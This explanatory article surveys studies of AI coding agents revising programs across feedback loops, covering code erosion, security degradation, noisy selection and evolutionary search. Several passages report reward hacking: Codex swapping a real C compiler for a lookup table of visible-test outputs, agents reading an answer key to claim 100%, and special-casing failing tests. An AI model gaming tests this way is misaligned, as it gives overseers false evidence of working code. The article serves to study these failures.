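*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage in 15 models. The benchmark's latest version has 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints, where a checkpoint is a new set of requirements for the same program. In one problem, the model has to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find exact text and regular expression matches in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java.

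The agent starts with an empty folder and chooses its own design, which it then has to live with. If $x_i$ is the specification at checkpoint $i$ and $y_i$ the resulting program, then

$$y_i = \pi(x_i, y_{i-1}).$$

Each checkpoint starts a new conversation, and only the working folder carries over, so a growing history $h_t$ of earlier attempts can't explain a decline from one checkpoint to the next. The damage is in the code, so clearing the context would not remove it. The agent still reads its old code, which may lead it to give new code the same structure.

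SlopCodeBench also lacks the feedback $v_t$, and its task changes every time. Agents see the specification and its examples, but never the hidden tests or their results. The benchmark therefore measures how agents extend a program as requirements change, rather than how they repair one under fixed feedback. Some added complexity is unavoidable when a program has to do more. In a loop with a fixed task, only the failures shown in the feedback would push agents to add branches.

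### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, $\text{CC}$, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than its number of branches. Each function $f$ gets a mass that also depends on its number of lines of code, $\text{SLOC}$:

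$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}.$$

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}.$$

Suppose the duration converter belongs to a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the options | 3 | 16 | 12 |
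| Convert the duration | 15 | 64 | 120 |
| Print the result | 2 | 36 | 12 |

Only the converter is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/144, or 0.83. Before the model added weeks, the converter had a complexity of 7 and erosion was 0. In a program this small, erosion jumps when a single function crosses the threshold. If the converter had a complexity of 10, erosion would still be 0, but with a complexity of 11 and 49 lines, erosion would be 0.76.

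Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines}\,\cup\,\text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}.$$

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are duplicates or are flagged by a set of 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. If the rules flag 20 lines of a 100-line program, 15 lines are duplicates, and 5 lines are both, verbosity is 0.30 because each line counts only once.

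### What happened over the checkpoints

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of a program's most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program that manages computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, its main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The program first used a standard Python library to read the user's options, but by the end the model had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each with two nearly identical branches. The model never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

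The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns grew by 0.3%. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post about an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark, describes one case. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function to read numbers in a circuit simulator. At the next checkpoint, the simulator also had to accept an unknown value, X, so the model copied the whole function and changed a few lines in the copy. It edited neither version in the remaining four checkpoints, while the file grew to 5,204 lines.

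The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent solved a whole problem. That figure is low partly because a checkpoint counts only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and the tests of core functions at 66.8%. Across all models, the pass rate for core functions fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled.

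The data barely support the conclusion that eroded code caused the later failures. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, which is practically zero. Program length correlated more strongly with that pass rate, at −0.212. Length also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint (0.502) much better than erosion did (0.167). Later checkpoints may simply be harder. The main reason to count erosion as damage is older software engineering research that associates eroded code with slower changes and higher maintenance costs.

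### Is human code any better?

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, with up to 30 versions sampled from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which verbosity rises | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rises | 77% | 53% |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
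| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Human code gets more verbose almost as often as agents' code does, but far more slowly. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because each agent checkpoint adds a major feature to a small, young program, whereas many of the sampled versions of human code come from large, mature projects, where a single change barely affects an average.

The difference in level is more convincing, at least for erosion. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because the rules for wasteful code draw on patterns that the researchers had seen agents write. Duplication also isn't always a mistake. One of the few human repositories above the agents' average is Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has a separate implementation for each family of models.

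### Asking for better code

Two alternative prompts tested whether agents would write cleaner code when asked. The anti-slop prompt lists habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, needless checks and long chains of conditions. The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan before coding and clean up afterwards. The table gives averages over all checkpoints.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
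|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but the code still got worse at about the same rate, an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with cleaner code than it began with.

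The better starting level is still worth having. GPT-5.5's erosion was 28 points lower with the anti-slop prompt. Losing that advantage at 1.3 points per checkpoint would take more than 20 checkpoints, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. The more serious drawback is that GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints with that prompt and 13 fewer with the other.

### Newer models

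A public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, has results for several models from the second half of 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
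| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Progress on this benchmark has been slower than on most others. GPT-6 Astra's best result is only three checkpoints above GPT-5.5's. Astra's verbosity at the highest effort setting is below the human average, but all the erosion figures are still well above the human average.

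These are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next. The leaderboard also combines results from different prompts without labelling which prompt was used. One of its entries for GPT-5.4 has the same scores as the anti-slop run, so a low score for another model may also reflect its prompt.

### When the score replaces the goal

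A revision can also raise the score without achieving the goal that the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In the duration example, the special case `if text == "2h": return 120` makes the failing test pass but does not handle "3h". Reward hacking usually comes from training, but a loop can produce it without changing the model, because each round shows the model which revisions raise the score.

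*Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early account of loops in which a measured score rises while harmful side effects grow, though the models of that time are now far out of date. Suppose an agent writes posts for a company and learns after each one how many people responded. If angry posts get more responses, the posts may become angrier every round while the only number in the feedback keeps improving. Pan, Jones and colleagues found that the effect grew with more rounds of feedback, both when a model reworked its output and when it changed its general way of acting. Better prompts and larger models did not solve the problem. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a narrower case, in which one model both wrote and graded essays. It tested whether the model's grades drifted away from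 those of human readers who used the same criteria.

Nobody seems to have repeated Pan and colleagues' experiments on current models, but related work has looked for the same behaviour in models newer than theirs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised a prompt to get higher marks from a model acting as judge. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the loop arrived at a prompt that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. This raised the marks without improving the explanations. In other runs the agent found the answer key, and those runs reported 100% on all six sets of tasks, where honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

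In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep a correct program when its score is faulty. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program could never pass every test. In each round, the model saw one failed test. Once its program was correct, only the two altered tests could fail.

All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lower on the correct hidden tests in later rounds than on their first drafts. For most, the largest drop came in the first round. GPT-5's score then fluctuated as the feedback alternated between correct and incorrect tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved steadily in runs with correct tests. Blatant special cases were fairly rare. More often, the model treated its original reading of the problem as mistaken and began to solve a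 different one.

Training strongly affected the number of such revisions. For the small model Qwen3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks raised it from 229 to 855, while training that also included wrong tests lowered it to 85. Over eight rounds of revision, the success rate of the model trained with wrong tests rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, while that of the model trained without them fell from 47.0% to 41.4%.

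### Passing the visible tests

Wrong tests are an extreme case. Ordinary tests are correct but incomplete, and Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much that matters in long loops. Agents had to build 30 large programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, and could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, as the specification requires. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates,

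$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Nearly all agents ended close to 100% on the visible tests. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. More rounds did not close the gap, and in the worst cases it often widened.

In one run, Codex was meant to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the outputs instead of compiling the code. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the loop replaced it with the lookup program, which scored higher on the visible tests.

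Such deliberate tricks were rare. More commonly, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, like the separate branches in the duration converter. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from joined tables.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. An honest agent that struggles to combine features would also show a gap. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for a database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent had lacked the right feedback. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks, and for the C compiler it grew by 25 points. The gap can also widen while a program improves. If a program's score rises from 50% to 100% on the visible tests and from 45% to 70% on the hidden ones, the gap grows from 5 points to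 30.

### Security flaws

Security is easy to lose this way because a program can pass all its functional tests without the code that protects it from attackers. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no flaws. GPT-4o, now an old model, revised each one ten times under four kinds of request. Early revisions averaged 2.1 flaws, those in rounds 3 to 7 averaged 4.7, and those in rounds 8 to 10 averaged 6.2.

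| Request in each round | Distinct flaws found |
|---|---|
| Add features | 158 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 |
| Improve it | 67 |
| Make it more secure | 38 |

In one series of requests for efficiency, GPT-4o removed a check on the size of memory blocks in the first round. By the tenth, the code was at risk of buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its memory. Requests for more security did the least harm, but they also added flaws, for instance when the model replaced standard encryption functions with its own. GPT-4o received no test results or scanner reports, so these figures apply to revision with no check on security.

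In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 programs, each revised ten times. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the series of revisions ended with more flaws than they started with. For three other models, they counted only serious flaws, which increased in 10.5% of the series with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The stricter count accounts for some of the difference, so it isn't clear how much safer these models are than GPT-4o.

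One remedy is to run a security scanner after every round and reject any revision with new warnings. With GPT-5-Nano, this eliminated the increases in serious flaws that the scanner could detect. Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the code for flaws that the scanner misses. The table shows how many of 96 series ended with more of these flaws than they started with. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

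| Check after each round | Series with more hidden flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Scanner | 20 |
| Functional tests | 22 |
| Functional tests and scanner | 12 |
| Functional tests, scanner, limit on size of changes and list of protected code | 2 |

When asked to simplify the code in one example, the model deleted a function that checked users' input. The remaining code matched none of the scanner's rules, so the scanner gave no warning.

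Chen, Bian and colleagues conclude that a scanner can make hidden damage worse, perhaps because a clean scan leads the model to make bigger changes. The numbers are too small to establish that. A rise from 12 series to 20 could easily be chance, and the count was back at 12 when functional tests were used alongside the scanner. It is safer to conclude that the scanner didn't help with flaws outside its rules.

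The last row of the table is much stronger evidence. In that version, the program lists the functions and patterns that protect the code, such as input checks and permission checks, and rejects any revision that removes one without an equivalent replacement. The loop therefore explicitly checks a quality that it had not checked before. However, it rejected 39% of all revisions and completed only 77% of the requested changes, even with retries.

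## Keeping the best draft, undoing changes and starting again

A loop can reject a revision only if it still has the earlier draft. If the program saves every draft with its score, the loop can return the highest-scoring draft instead of the last one, and a bad round cannot lower the score of the draft it returns. In the invented ten-task table, keeping the best draft for each task would have left eight right answers after five rounds instead of three.

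Keeping the best draft is the simplest reason why some long loops keep improving. The model doesn't have to revise well, or even as well as it did at the start. If one revision in twenty beats the best draft so far, 100 rounds produce about five improvements, and the other 95 use time and money but leave the best draft unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if the score reflects true quality. Keeping the best draft doesn't protect against damage that the score misses, and it can preserve that damage. In the *SpecBench* run where a table of stored outputs replaced a real C compiler, the table was the highest-scoring draft.

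### When the highest score is partly luck

Most scores are estimates. Suppose a loop writes programs that answer questions, and each has a true accuracy of 60%. The loop tests each program on 100 fresh questions, so each measured score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/100}$, or about 4.9 percentage points. The table shows how high the best measured score will be on average.

| Drafts compared | Highest score, 100 questions each | Highest score, 400 questions each |
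|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 66% | 63% |
| 20 | 69% | 65% |
| 100 | 72% | 66% |

A plot of the best score so far would climb by 12 points over 100 drafts, although no draft is better than any other. (If all the drafts answer the same questions, some of the luck is common to all of them and the climb is smaller.)

Noise in the scores can also make the loop keep the wrong draft. If the current draft is truly 65% accurate and a revision is 62% accurate, the revision will still score higher on 100 questions about a third of the time, and the loop will then replace the better draft with the worse one. A lucky score can also cause the loop to reject a better draft. Once a draft with a true accuracy of 60% has scored 69%, a new draft with a true accuracy of 65% has only about a one in five chance of beating it.

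A separate test set corrects the first of these problems. The loop chooses a draft using one set of questions, called the validation set, and then scores that draft once on different questions, the test set. In the example above, the winning draft's score would drop from 72% to about 60%. This works only if nobody uses the test result to choose another draft, since the test set would then become a second validation set. A test set corrects only the reported score, so the loop may still have chosen the wrong draft.

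Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this kind of luck in searches for scaffolds, which here are programs that answer maths questions through a series of calls to a model. Three search methods each chose a scaffold by its score on the 2024 AIME. All three scaffolds did more than 10% worse on the 2025 contest, while hand-written scaffolds that took a majority vote did about 5% worse. The 2025 contest may have been harder, but that would not explain why the scaffolds chosen by search dropped more. When Gideoni and colleagues ran those scaffolds ten times on the same 2024 questions, their accuracy was lower than during the search.

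Their remedy is to test every candidate briefly, then retest the top 20% with more repetitions. They estimate this costs half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly. The scaffold chosen this way did better than those from the ordinary searches and about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Seven rounds on clinical notes

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of rescuing a loop that was getting worse. Each draft was a prompt for getting Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, to recognise a symptom in a doctor's note. The first draft was just the symptom's name. In each of seven rounds, the same model studied its wrong answers on 200 development notes and rewrote the prompt. Another 200 notes formed the validation set, which was used as a test set.

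The first remedy was a guiding agent that told the system to abandon its approach and try another when a round brought no improvement. The second was a selector that let all seven rounds finish and then chose the prompt with the best score on the development notes. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 combines the share of flagged notes that mention the symptom with the share of notes mentioning the symptom that are flagged.

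| | Brain fog | Chest pain | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notes with the symptom | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| First round | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Last round | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| With the guiding agent | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Chosen by the selector | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Best round in hindsight | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The selector avoided the decline by choosing the first round for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds added nothing to the result. For chest pain and shortness of breath, even the best later prompt was hardly better than the first, but for brain fog the selector missed a prompt that scored 0.44.

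The brain fog results depended on very few patients. A word list that flagged every note had an F1 of 0.058, which implies that six of the 200 validation notes mentioned brain fog. Finding one of the six with one false alarm gives an F1 of 0.25, and finding two with one false alarm gives 0.44, so the difference between the chosen prompt and the best one could be a single patient. The development notes presumably had about as few cases, too few for any method to choose a prompt reliably.

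The case against the guiding agent also rests mainly on brain fog, where it reached 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the validation notes. For shortness of breath it did as well as the selector. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, draws the lesson "Don't try to steer a chaotic process." Three prompts and one old model are limited evidence for such a broad lesson. But in some rounds for brain fog, the loop scored 95% accuracy while detecting no cases, so the choice of score matters as much as the rule for choosing a draft.

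### Returning to the last good draft

A loop can also undo a harmful revision immediately and continue from the previous draft. This stops damage from building up, and the next round's feedback isn't about errors the bad revision introduced.

How much this helps depends on how well the program recognises a bad revision. Suppose it undoes a share $d$ of the revisions that break a right draft and, by mistake, a share $f$ of those that repair a wrong one. The corruption rate falls to $g(1-d)$ and the correction rate to $c(1-f)$, so accuracy settles at

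$$p^* = \frac{c(1-f)}{c(1-f)+g(1-d)}.$$

With $c = 0.20$ and $g = 0.10$, accuracy settled at 0.67 in the earlier example. If the program undoes 80% of the harmful revisions and 20% of the helpful ones, it settles at 0.89. But if the check is no better than chance, $d$ equals $f$, the two terms cancel, and accuracy still settles at 0.67. Undoing revisions then only makes the loop take longer to reach that level.

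*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) tested undoing changes without environmental feedback. GPT-4, also an old model, had up to three rounds to correct its answer to each of 440 reasoning tasks. The program estimated how wrong each draft was from the agreement among five sampled answers, the model's stated confidence and its own check of its logic. If a revision raised this estimate by more than 0.1, the program went back to the previous draft.

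The full system reached an accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 77.1% without the undoing step. A revision raised the estimated error on 8.2% of tasks with the step and 15.6% without it. This second result is weak evidence, because the program used the same estimate to decide what to undo and to measure whether undoing had helped. Accuracy is a fairer measure, but the gain is only 12 tasks out of 440, which could be partly chance.

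Undoing a revision doesn't stop the model from making it again. If random sampling is turned off and every trace of the failed revision is deleted, the model gets the same input as before and will write the same revision. The loop that Cagan and colleagues studied had sampling turned off. When a prompt scored worse than the one before, the system returned to the earlier prompt and showed the model the failed one as an example to avoid. This prevents the repetition but puts a failed draft back into the context, which risks contextual drag.

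Under this rule, the loop might have rejected the seventh prompt in an eighth round. The drop in the table's last-round scores therefore applies to the newest draft, which isn't necessarily the one the loop would have continued from.

### Stopping at the first success

Stopping as soon as a draft passes its tests keeps the model from breaking finished work. It doesn't help with problems that arise before a draft first passes, or with errors that the tests miss.

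*ATLAS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that turns compiled programs back into LLVM IR, the internal language of a widely used compiler. The model writes a draft using similar examples. A second agent reads the compiler's messages and any failed tests, finds the lines involved and proposes a local repair. A third applies the repair and reruns the checks. The table shows the share of functions that passed all their tests.

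| Round | Functions that pass | Share of the remaining failures fixed in the round |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 56.9% | |
| 1 | 78.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 32% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 18% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 5% |
| 7 | 95.0% | 4% |

Nearly all of the gain came by the fifth round, where Zhu and colleagues set the normal limit. The easy functions leave the loop first here too, so the falling share in the last column doesn't show that the model's repairs got worse. The drafts stayed about as similar to the original code as they were at the start, which fits small repairs better than wholesale rewriting.

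These figures come from Gemini 3. A stopping rule can only preserve a success that the model has already produced, so results also depend on the model. With the same procedure, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 68.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 42.8% and GPT-4o reached 37.9%.

### Revising against sampling again

A model can use its compute to write independent drafts, each from the original task alone, instead of revising one draft. This removes self-conditioning, contextual drag, long histories and repeated failed drafts, but it also discards any partial progress and the information in the feedback.

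If a check stops the loop at the first success, revising is better than starting again when $c > p$, where $c$ is the chance that a revision repairs the draft and $p$ is the chance that a fresh draft is right, both measured on the tasks that are still unsolved. Earlier results suggest starting again for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME problems, where reading a wrong draft cut its accuracy to a third, but revising for GPT-5.6 Sol when it has to meet an exact word count, which it rarely did on a first draft. The choice also depends on compute and time, since a small repair can take much less compute than a new program, while fresh drafts can all run at the same time.

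$S^*$ (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. It writes 16 programs in parallel, gives each up to two rounds of debugging, and then chooses one. The table shows the percentage of 511 programming problems solved by some of the models, all of which are now old.

| Model | One program | Majority vote of 16 | One program with debugging | $S^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 51.7 | 61.3 |
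| QwQ 32B | 62.1 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 69.1 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 85.7 |
| o1-mini | 76.5 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 85.3 |

Debugging alone produces at most three programs, while $S^*$ produces up to 48, so the table can't show whether sampling or revising makes better use of an equal budget. For every model, though, combining the two beat a vote among 16 programs.

Harmful revision probably doesn't explain QwQ's drop after debugging. A correct program passes the example tests that come with the problem, so if the loop stops once those tests pass, debugging can't break it. Each experiment ran only once, so the drop may be due to chance. GPT-4o mini also did the debugging for the reasoning models, so a weaker model was repairing a stronger one's code.

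Choosing among finished programs is a large part of the difficulty. Problems in the CodeContests benchmark have an average of two example tests and about 202 hidden ones, so many wrong programs pass the examples. $S^*$ compares programs in pairs. The model writes an input on which the two may behave differently, the system runs both, and the model picks the better one after seeing the outputs. With eight samples from QwQ, $S^*$ solved 69.7% of problems in one experiment, compared with 64.3% for a random choice among programs that passed the examples. On CodeContests, $S^*$ raised o1-mini's score from 32.7% to 48.5%, but a perfect selector would have reached 58.2% with the same programs.

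### Branching from several drafts

Always continuing from the highest-scoring draft can stop the model from finishing a better design. In the duration converter described earlier, a version that replaced 15 special cases with a table and a loop might fail several tests at first. A refinement process that accepts only improvements would discard that version before the model could fix it.

Branching avoids this by keeping an archive of drafts and continuing from several of them, including some with lower scores, so the search can't get stuck on one bad line of work. But it doesn't help if the score measures quality poorly, and it uses much of the budget on drafts that never lead to a better one.

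The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as combining evolutionary computation with code written by language models. The model proposes changes to existing programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the search builds on the most promising ones. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, it matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. In one case, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere without overlapping, beating the previous record of 592.

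Such problems suit a long search because the score is exact. A computer can check whether 593 spheres overlap, so the record can't be due to a lucky measurement. Google has since used the system to find structures for proofs in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* stresses that results in this field need either a proof of correctness that a computer can confirm or certification by a human expert. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement was stronger when the signal used to check it was more reliable.

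Long searches can go wrong in the same way as short ones when their scores don't cover everything. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches of 100 iterations each, using four open systems. They rescored the best programs for ten programming contest problems on the contest's hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they tried. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

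Recurrence also happens in these searches. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Keeping the best program prevents this repetition from making the result worse, but the repetition still uses up part of the search budget.

### How much of the gain comes from revision?

Like a first-success curve, the best score would rise even if every draft ignored the earlier ones. But independent drafts follow a simple rule that can serve as a yardstick. If they are all equally good on average, each of the first $t$ drafts is equally likely to be the best of them, so draft $t$ sets a new record with probability $1/t$. In 100 drafts, the best score then improves

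$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2$$

times after the first draft, and the best draft is as likely to come in the first half as in the second.

Pelleriti and colleagues found that searches on programming contest problems typically reached their best program 49% of the way through, about what would be expected if every program were an independent draft. On mathematical problems, the typical point was 75%, which suggests that later programs did build on earlier ones. A search that improves quickly and then stalls could also produce the contest figure, so it doesn't prove that revision was useless. In fact, the best contest program was typically four edits away from the starting program, and the best mathematical program six, though most edits in the searches did not contribute to these programs.

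In the loops that Tam and colleagues ran with GPT-6 models, 10–12% of attempts after the first tenth of the rounds set a new best. Independent drafts would have done so about 2.5% of the time in the 100-round runs and 5% in the 50-round runs. Selection alone can't explain that difference, so reading earlier attempts must have helped.

Gideoni and colleagues compared selection with revision directly. One method sampled independent programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the best. The other sampled a batch, showed the model some of the programs that had run successfully, chosen at random, and then sampled another batch. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, the second method did better on four, worse on two and equally well on three. It also did better on seven of ten machine-learning competitions. Revision therefore seems to improve on selection alone, though not on every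 problem.

They also compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate system that chooses which programs to build on. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four of the nine mathematical problems, and the batch method did so on six. The comparison uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so it can't show that the added complexity is useless. The best of the three methods found 438 spheres, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions.

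How people set up the problem can matter more than revision or selection. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three cheaper methods reached 0.3482.

More rounds can also improve results very little. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), OpenEvolve scored 0.850 on held-out data after ten evaluations and peaked at 0.862 after about 1,000, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

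### Current models over 40 hours of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models improve their work through repeated experiments. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model chose each experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model read the results and planned the next one. Each run had 40 hours on one GPU. The model saw only the validation score of each submission, but its final result was a hidden test score, so a lucky validation score didn't count.

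The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits.

Newer models also keep improving for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score in the last ten hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. If each submission were equally likely to be the best, and submissions came at a steady rate, the best one would fall in that last quarter of the time in about 25% of runs. GPT-5 therefore improved late no more often than expected by chance, while Fable 5.1 did so much more often. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

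Even the newer models handled noise less well than people did. The best human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

In a further test on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation scores and the method of final scoring. Claude Opus 5.0 and the older Opus 4.5 then lost at least half their efficiency, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that seemed likely to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real result poorly.
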